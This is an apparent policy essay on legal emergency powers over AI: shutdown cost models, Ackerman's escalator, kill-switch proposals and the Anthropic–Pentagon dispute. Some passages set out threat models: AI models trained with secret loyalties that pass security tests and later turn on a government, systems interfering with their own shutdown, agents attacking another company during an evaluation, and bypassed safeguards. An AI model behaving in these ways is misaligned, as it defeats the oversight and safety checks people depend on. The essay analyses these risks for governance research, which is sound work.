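A simple calculation shows why delay worries people. Suppose an AI system is spreading through computer networks and the harm doubles every two days. After t days, the harm is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/2)

where H₀ is the harm when somebody raises the alarm. Ten days of deliberation allow five doublings, so the harm grows 32 times. In the seven days that Congress took to authorise force in 2001, it would grow about 11 times, and in the two weeks that the financial rescue took, 128 times. Over the 45 days before the Patriot Act, it would grow almost six million times, though any real outbreak would run out of computers to infect long before that.

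The harm caused by delay depends on the doubling time. If the harm doubled every 30 days, ten days of debate would increase it by only about 26 percent, which might be acceptable in exchange for a better decision. Officials would have to estimate the rate early in the crisis, when they had the least data.

The calculation also assumes that the alarm is true. Suppose instead that the danger is real with probability p, and that ten days are enough to find out. Let the harm at the time of the alarm be 1 unit. A full shutdown of the AI systems involved costs 10 units, because hospitals and businesses rely on them. A ten-day pause costs 2 units, stops the harm from growing, and ends if the alarm proves false. The expected costs are:

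- 10 + p for a full shutdown at once
- 2 + 11p for a pause, followed by a full shutdown if the danger is real
- 42p for deliberation while the systems keep running, followed by a full shutdown if the danger is real

| Chance that the danger is real | Shut down at once | Pause, then decide | Deliberate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
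| 90% | 10.9 | 11.9 | 37.8 |

If the government can only choose between shutting down at once and deliberating, it should shut down when the chance of real danger is above about 24 percent. If a shutdown does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the chance has to be above 76 percent. The harm might be that great if the shutdown crippled essential services, or if the leader who ordered it kept the powers afterwards.

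Losses from false alarms also accumulate. If one alarm in fifty is real, a government that always orders an immediate shutdown loses 501 units over fifty alarms, while one that always deliberates first loses 42. After 49 unnecessary shutdowns, companies might also ignore the fiftieth order.

Very large stakes can justify tolerating more false alarms. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make, and expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The public would accept this false alarm rate of 99 percent because each plotter could destroy a city. Someone who thinks an AI system might kill everyone could defend shutting it down even if the odds that the threat was real were lower still. But an official would still need evidence that this particular danger is plausible.

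Critics of emergency rule often say that frightened leaders overestimate threats, which would make false alarms common. Posner and Vermeule deny that panic drives executives, and even *Foolish Deference* (2007), the Brennan Center's critical review of their book, calls their arguments on this point cogent. But a calm official with a poor test for dangerous AI would also raise false alarms.

In the table, the pause does best over a wide range of probabilities, from about 6 percent to 80 percent. It needs officials who can order it within hours and a way to ensure that it ends, which is an argument for shutdown powers with legal limits.

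### Centralising to build AI first, or to stop it

People who want one authority in charge of AI may want that authority to do opposite things. Some want a government to build the most powerful systems before its rivals can, and others want it to prevent anyone from building them.

The usual model for building first is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project follows it. In late 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan-style programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. Common Dreams reports that the order describes a race for global technological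 dominance and calls the task comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order left the frontier developers in private hands, which is far short of the takeover Aschenbrenner predicts.

A single national project might be safer in some ways than a race between companies. If it had all the country's best researchers and computers, it could delay a launch without losing to a domestic competitor. It could also guard its models more closely than a company would. But it would still face pressure from foreign competitors, and because its supporters justify it by the need to beat them, it will find it hard to slow down for safety unless it has a comfortable lead.

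The clearest recent proposal to stop is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment.

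According to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times says it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

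The proposal is highly centralised, but Congress would have to debate and pass it, and the ban and the department would be permanent, so it isn't an emergency decree. It also addresses the worry that a competent agency takes too long to build. Development would stop first and resume only when the agency was ready, so a slow start would delay the companies instead of exposing the public to danger.

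Defining what the law forbids is difficult. The press release describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk quotes a summary of the bill with a broader definition, which includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On a loose reading, some existing models might qualify, and the department would then have great power over which models remained legal.

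A ban requires less concentration of AI capability than a national project does. An authority that only inspects and refuses permission never has to own the most powerful AI. Corrupt officials who took over such an authority could block useful research or favour certain companies, but they wouldn't automatically control a superintelligent system, as they would if they took over a national project that had built one first.

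### One point of failure

If one body makes every decision, a single mistake or a corrupt leader can affect everyone. Bostrom raises this objection to his own proposal, writing that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. AI could make such a seizure of power easier.

His reply is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information the task requires. Suppose three offices must consent, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that all three do is 0.1 percent if the risks are independent, but they wouldn't be if one president appointed all three heads.

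The protection also slows action somewhat. If each office has a 90 percent chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all three do is only 73 percent. A designer can reduce the problem by making a short pause easy to order and hard to extend, since speed matters most at the start.

Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This is plausible, particularly after a disaster that frightens the public. But it assumes that the careful project would keep its safeguards during a panic, and the government might find it quicker to remove them than to build a new system.

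### Losing the people who disagree

Legislatures are slow partly because many people have a say, and some of them know things the executive doesn't. Posner and Vermeule accept that this diversity makes legislatures good at deliberating, but they argue that the delay it causes is especially harmful in a crisis.

Posner and Vermeule's own evidence suggests that even a short debate can help. In 2008, the Treasury asked for money to buy mortgage-related assets from struggling firms. Congress first rejected the plan, then passed a version that also allowed the Treasury to buy shares in the firms, a power the administration hadn't requested. The Bush administration soon switched from buying assets to putting capital into banks. Posner and Vermeule cite the switch to show that the executive chose the policy. It did, but the delay had also produced a law that gave it more options.

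The Manhattan Project shows how dissent inside a secret programme can fail. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat. Bostrom recounts that Szilard argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area. After the war, many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had no control over policy.

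A national AI project could make it harder for employees to act on their objections. An employee who thinks a private company is reckless can resign, join a competitor or speak to the press. In a single classified project, the same person might have no competitor to join and could go to prison for speaking to the press. The project could give internal critics direct access to a legislative committee with security clearance, which would allow some dissent while preserving some secrecy. That would help only if the committee could delay the project. In 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists raised concerns about using the atomic bomb but had no power to delay its use.

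### Provoking rival states

An open attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could frighten other countries into attacking the project. In a 2025 strategy paper described by Common Dreams, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that rivals would sabotage such an attempt, possibly by attacking data centres. When the US-China commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race".

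Supporters of a national project can answer that rivals will build the technology anyway, so restraint would only give them the lead. Fear of Germany made this argument persuasive in the 1940s. But the American lead in atomic weapons was short. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war with help from spies, and Bostrom says it would have taken only another year or two without them. If a lead in AI were equally brief, a country would have provoked its rivals for a temporary advantage. A lead that AI helped to extend might last longer, but rivals who expected this would have even more reason to attack early.

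A ban threatens other countries much less, but they might ignore it. The Sanders bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Export controls might slow a rival down, but they could also convince it that the United States wanted an advantage rather than a common limit. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would do as well as a treaty. A country that is only slightly ahead would provoke the others by trying to become that superpower.

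## The case for emergency powers limited in advance

Supporters of limited emergency powers think that a legislature too slow to manage a crisis can still decide in advance who may act, on what evidence and for how long. They want the law that allows a quick shutdown or pause to also set the terms for ending it, before anyone has a reason to use that power.

### Ackerman's escalator

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a detailed design of this kind in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack leads to a more repressive law than the last. He didn't think a strict defence of every right would stop the cycle, because politicians who seemed unable to act would override the objections. He would therefore allow harsh measures for a short time, including detention without the usual evidence, but make them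 harder to extend at each vote through what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator".

| Period | Support needed in the legislature | Share that can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature isn't sitting | None | Nobody |
| Next two or three months | A majority | Half |
| Next two months | 60% | Just over 40% |
| Next two months | 70% | Just over 30% |
| Every two months after that | 80% | Just over 20% |

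To last a year, an emergency would need approval in six votes, the last three by 80 percent majorities. Ackerman thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain such majorities unless the attacks continue.

He also expects the later votes to affect behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly, and the governing party can't easily campaign as the country's only saviour. A legislator with doubts can vote for the emergency at first, when a majority is certain anyway, and later oppose another extension on the grounds that she has already supported it twice.

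Ackerman checked whether enough such legislators exist. In the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, 115 of the 435 members of the House sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of the votes it scored. Only 88 votes are needed to defeat a motion that requires an 80 percent majority. But fewer members might vote to end an emergency, because that is harder than voting with a civil liberties group on an ordinary day.

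Ackerman designed the escalator for attacks that frighten a country without threatening its existence. He argues that emergency powers should reassure the public and prevent a second attack, and that the need for reassurance fades. But some AI dangers might last. If criminals stole the weights of a model that could help them make a biological weapon, the weights would be just as dangerous eight months later, when a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency.

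That is less of a problem than it seems, because the escalator applies only to emergency powers. A simple majority could still pass an ordinary law about stolen weights, and seven months is a reasonable time to do it. The high thresholds would cause more trouble in a country whose legislature can't pass ordinary laws either.

### Current proposals for AI

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement. Such a requirement had been part of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, dated 16 November, recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens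 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in Congress. In October, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on what governors may do in an AI emergency. The table's details of California's plan come mainly from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and its details of the federal bill come from a 13 July draft on Lieu's website.

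| | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act | Cato Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | An incident that has already happened, such as ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or a system that interferes with its own shutdown | Objective findings, possibly by a technical body independent of the company involved |
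| **Decision-maker** | State officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The governor, with approval from the legislature within a period such as 14 days |
| **Duration** | Until the imminent danger has passed | No expiry date | A fixed period, with a new vote for each renewal |
| **Court review** | The order takes effect at once, but the developer can ask a court to suspend it | The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court for review | Cites a Michigan ruling against an open-ended emergency law |
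| **Later inquiry** | The state's emergency office investigates every order and updates its guidance | An audit checks compliance, and the Secretary reports to Congress | New evidence before each renewal |

Neither government plan had become law as of the latest reports. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry in a database of legislation, listed the federal bill as in committee in late August. California's recommendations aren't binding, and state legislators couldn't propose new bills until 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

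California's trigger would let officials act before any harm occurs, though CalMatters reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves. Under Lieu's draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. The draft also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation. A company in the same position could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government would presumably reply that a break-in at another company is no longer a test. It would be better to settle that question in the bill than during an attack.

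Officials also have to learn of incidents in time. Lieu's draft gives companies 15 days to report one. If harm doubled every two days, it would grow to about 181 times its initial level by that deadline. California's law also allows 15 days, but developers must report an imminent threat within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The November recommendations would shorten the normal deadline to 48 hours, and at the same rate the harm would only double by then.

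The weakest part of both government plans is how an order ends. California would lift it when the danger has passed, but the officials who judge that may be the ones who gave the order. Under the federal draft, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Both plans require the company to persuade someone to end the shutdown, whereas Ackerman and the Cato Institute would have the government persuade the legislature to continue it, so the power would lapse if the legislature did nothing.

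The proposals are compatible. A legislature could adopt California's trigger and its compulsory investigation, and add the Cato Institute's 14-day limit.

### Powers that already reach AI

Without a new law, a government would use an old one written for another purpose, as the US government did in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order expressly states that it can't be used to require licences or advance approval for models. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

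The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as a sign that the government had no settled procedure for such cases. The episode also showed that the government can already take a model away from the public within days, although in this case it had meant to restrict only foreign nationals.

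Other existing laws could also reach AI:

- **The Defense Production Act.** This US law of 1950 allows a president to put government orders ahead of a company's other work and to demand information from industry. President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety tests, and officials threatened in 2026 to use it against Anthropic. It is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop. Much of the act expires unless Congress renews it.
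- **Governors' disaster laws.** Many US states define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The Cato Institute points out that a declaration often allows a governor to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. In California, the Legislative Analyst’s Office (2025), which advises the legislature, has recommended stronger oversight of the governor's emergency powers.
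- **The UK's Civil Contingencies Act.** This 2004 law allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption of electronic communications. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new ones, and the majority required never rises.

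The British law comes closest to Ackerman's design. The American laws are broad and vague about AI, so the choice in the United States is partly between a new, limited power and old powers written for other purposes.

### How much evidence an order needs

A trigger such as "compelling evidence" is harder to apply than it looks, because real catastrophes are rare. Suppose one in every 200 alerts about an AI system concerns a real threat, and a test detects 95 percent of real threats but also flags 5 percent of harmless cases.

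Out of 20,000 alerts, 100 are real and 19,900 are not. The test correctly flags 95 of the real threats and wrongly flags 995 harmless cases. The chance that a positive result is real is therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 995) = 8.7 percent

An official who hears that the test is "95 percent accurate" may think the danger is almost certain, when the test raises more than ten false alarms for every real threat it detects. Catching 99 percent of real threats would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only about 9.0 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise it to 32 percent.

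Repeating the check with a different test of the same quality helps much more. The table combines these figures with the losses assumed earlier, which were 10 units for a full shutdown and 2 for a ten-day pause.

| Evidence | Chance that the threat is real | Real threats still flagged, out of 100 | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert | 0.5% | 100 | Investigate while the system runs |
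| One positive test | 9% | 95 | Pause |
| Two positive tests | 64% | 90 | Pause |
| Three positive tests | 97% | 86 | Shut down |

This supports graduated orders, under which officials could slow or pause a system after one positive test but would need stronger evidence to shut it down completely. Requiring all three tests to be positive would miss 14 of every 100 real threats. An official whose only option was a full shutdown would therefore have to choose between frequent false alarms and missed disasters.

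The calculation assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. If all three used the same method, a system that fooled one would probably fool the others, and a false alarm on one would probably recur on the others. California's plan to license several independent verifiers could help if they don't all use the same method. CalMatters reports that an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting the companies choose.

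Under the federal draft, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures: slowing a system down, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, or moving its users to a backup. California would require the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The Cato Institute wouldn't let a company's internal warning justify emergency powers until someone independent had examined it. That makes sense for a full shutdown, but a credible internal warning should be enough for a short pause, since the independent check could take longer than the pause.

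### Who decides and what goes off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They wrote after a poll found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. A politician who proposes a kill switch can therefore expect some public support whether or not the details work.

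Their doubt about who decides applies to both government plans. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a political appointee, who might hesitate to act against a company close to the president or be too eager to act against a critic. Ackerman describes a Roman safeguard against overeager use. When the Senate called for a dictator, the consuls appointed one, but neither could appoint himself. About ninety dictators held office over three centuries, and none exceeded the six-month limit. Ackerman wouldn't copy the rule against self-appointment, because a modern country might have to replace a Churchill at the worst moment. For AI, a legislature could separate the roles more easily by requiring a technical body to confirm the danger before a politician gives the order. That body would need staff who could reach a conclusion overnight.

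What a shutdown order would turn off is partly a technical question. A frontier model may run in many data centres at once, and hospitals or power companies may depend on it. An order to the developer wouldn't stop a stolen copy, or a model whose weights are already public. The June export controls had the opposite problem, because they cut off millions of people the government didn't want to affect.

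Capability-based planning, an approach from defence, would deal with some of this in advance. Instead of writing a separate plan for every imaginable crisis, officials list the things they would need to be able to do in many different crises, and then practise them. For AI, the list might include:

- reaching the right person at each frontier developer within an hour
- suspending one customer or one capability without closing the whole model
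- moving essential services to an older model or a manual system
- preserving the model's weights and records for investigators
- checking that a shutdown has really happened

All of these would be useful whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty update or an AI system acting outside human control, so officials could start work before anyone agreed which cause was most likely. The federal draft already includes several of them, and California would require large developers to show that they can shut down their models. A rehearsal might also reveal that a power can't be used in practice. If a company had tried to restrict a model to US users in a rehearsal in May 2026, it would have been clear before June that the company couldn't do so.

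Limiting emergency powers in advance works only for dangers that officials can still control when they act. Even well-rehearsed officials could not recall model weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Preparing for a long list of crises is also expensive, so officials would still have to decide which ones were likely enough to prepare for.

### Whether the limits would hold

If Posner and Vermeule are right about how crises unfold, these limits would be weakest in the worst emergencies. A president who believed that millions of lives were at risk might ignore an expired authorisation, and legislators afraid of being blamed for a disaster might renew it every time. Courts have also failed in emergencies. In *Korematsu* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, and Congress waited until 1988 to compensate the people who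 were detained. Ackerman uses the case to argue against relying mainly on judges to restrain a government in a panic.

Governments do obey courts in less extreme disputes. Mayrell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* that a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic as a security risk in March 2026, and that the government certified its compliance eleven days later. There was no emergency, so the case is weak evidence of how a frightened government would behave.

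A time limit is better protection against an overlong shutdown of a model than against a seizure. When an order to stop a model expires, the company can lawfully restart it, and the government has to do something new to prevent that. If officials have seized the model, they still have it after their authority expires, and somebody has to make them give it back. This difference supports the Cato Institute's proposal to leave the power to commandeer property out of AI emergencies altogether.

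A government can also avoid the limits in a strict law by using a looser one. In 2020, Michigan's legislature refused to extend the governor's COVID emergency under a 1976 law that required its approval after 28 days. The governor continued the emergency under a 1945 law with no such requirement, until the state's supreme court struck that law down in October. A new AI law with a 14-day limit would have the same weakness unless it also barred officials from using the general disaster statutes for the same purpose.

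Legislators could also vote to remove the limits. Ackerman concedes that his escalator has no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution and proposes an ordinary statute instead. But a simple majority, with the president's signature, could repeal a statute that required 80 percent. The repeal would at least be public, which might deter a government that wanted to prolong an emergency quietly.

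Two other law professors, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, share this worry but suggest that officials in an extreme crisis might do better to break the law openly and ask the public to approve afterwards, so that no court has to stretch the law to excuse them. Ackerman replies that officials who present lawbreaking as a virtue may cause more panic and never stop breaking the law. This approach also has a practical difficulty for AI, because a shutdown needs the help of engineers and cloud companies, and some of them would refuse an order they knew was illegal or would call their lawyers first.

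That gives even a determined president a reason to want a law that authorises action in the first few days. Ackerman's week of unilateral action would cover most situations when nobody has time to ask permission, and an official who can act legally on the first night has less need to break the law. The hard case is a danger that is still growing in the second week, after the legislature has voted no and the president thinks the legislature is wrong.

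## The case that stronger states are themselves a danger

A government that can inspect, pause or take over AI development might misuse that ability without declaring an emergency. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and some researchers worry that AI will remove this limit on rulers' power.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights an "absent Leviathan", and a strong state that nobody outside it can restrain a "despotic Leviathan". In their account, liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between the two, where the state and society grow stronger together. As the state gets better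 at taxing and policing, citizens get better at organising, suing and voting, and their demands push the state to become more capable still.

On this view, a capable AI regulator becomes a threat if the people who could restrain it, such as judges, journalists and opposition legislators, fail to keep up with it.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. (Justin Bullock is not the Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.) Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep birth registers and demand financial reports. AGI could analyse far more data as it arrives and predict what individuals will do, which would help a despotic state. But if private groups had similar systems, they might organise faster than the state could respond, and the state could lose its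 authority.

Technology has shifted the balance between state and society before. Bullock and his co-authors cite an argument that factory employment made mass protest more likely and made suppressing it more damaging to ruling elites, which strengthened the public against them. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would do much less harm to a government, so society could become weaker even if the state gained no new powers.

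The theory is hard to apply to a particular decision because nobody has measured how wide the corridor is. Bullock and colleagues say the right balance differs between countries. They also give a reason to expect slower change, since better surveillance does little for a state that can't act on what it learns. In one field trial, an AI model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

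### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who work with the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make such refusals irrelevant, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

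A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. He would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to join a coup, or worry that one of them would warn the public. He could also do this legally, one department at a time. Most of the recent shifts toward autocracy have begun with elected leaders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to serve them while appearing to serve the company's customers. If the army then put that model into its robots, the robots might pass every security test and later turn on the government. Models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

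The third danger is that a small group inside a company or a government might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. The group could use this advantage to gain power step by step until nobody could stop it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Armies and ministries still run mostly on people, so the argument is a forecast. But most of these protections would need to be in place before a government could replace its staff with AI, because afterwards there might be no staff left to object.

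### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson find it hard to say whether merging projects would reduce racing or improve security overall, since it might intensify the race with China and create a more attractive target. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, which is the main reason they lean against it. With several projects, no group has the best AI to itself, and companies and the government can restrain one another. A single government project would put the army and the most capable AI under the same leaders.

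Having several projects also creates more opportunities for someone to misuse one. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. If there are five and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6 percent

If an attempt by a single project would always succeed, having five projects is safer only if the other four can stop an attempt more than 78 percent of the time. They might be able to do so if all five had similar capabilities. If one were a year ahead, the others might not notice its attempt, and the country would have the risks of several projects without the protection. The case for several projects therefore depends on keeping their capabilities fairly similar, which is hard to guarantee in a race.

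### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and an AI company fought in public over who should set limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began, relying mostly on facts that neither side contested.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

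That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

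Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company both as too dangerous to use and as essential to national security.

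Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He did not use the Defense Production Act.

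Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote down the department's reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

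Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
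| **Bad motive needed** | Yes | No |
| **Constitutional claims** | The government retaliated against speech and gave no hearing first | No violation |
| **Result** | Designation blocked permanently | Designation stays in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called that decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. But by August the government had abandoned much of his memo. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, and it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a model already running on military systems. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled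 that the government could not impose such broad penalties for criticism. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim about the separation of powers and, as MeriTalk reports, left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what a supplier does, not why. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted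 in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The ruling bars Claude from work for the Defense Department but not for the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

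The government replied that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

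### The government's position

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions, and the government has a serious point. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier trained its own moral limits into its products, a commander might find out during a battle that a system would not carry out a lawful order. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits, but such a call would be of little use during a missile attack.

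The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In that case, the two limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do. But the department could reply that a company allowed to write two exceptions to the law might later write many more.

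OpenAI's experience makes that reply less convincing. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its contracts with the department prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The wording may differ from Anthropic's in ways that matter to the department. Still, if OpenAI's account is right, the department can work with a supplier that sets such limits.

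The government's concerns are a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes army boots from using it in its accounts department, as Hegseth's original announcement would have done.

### What the case shows about courts

Lin's court made the government give evidence for its claims, and the most alarming claim did not hold up. She also issued her temporary order within a month of the designation, while the United States was fighting a war. This counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that courts act too late to matter.

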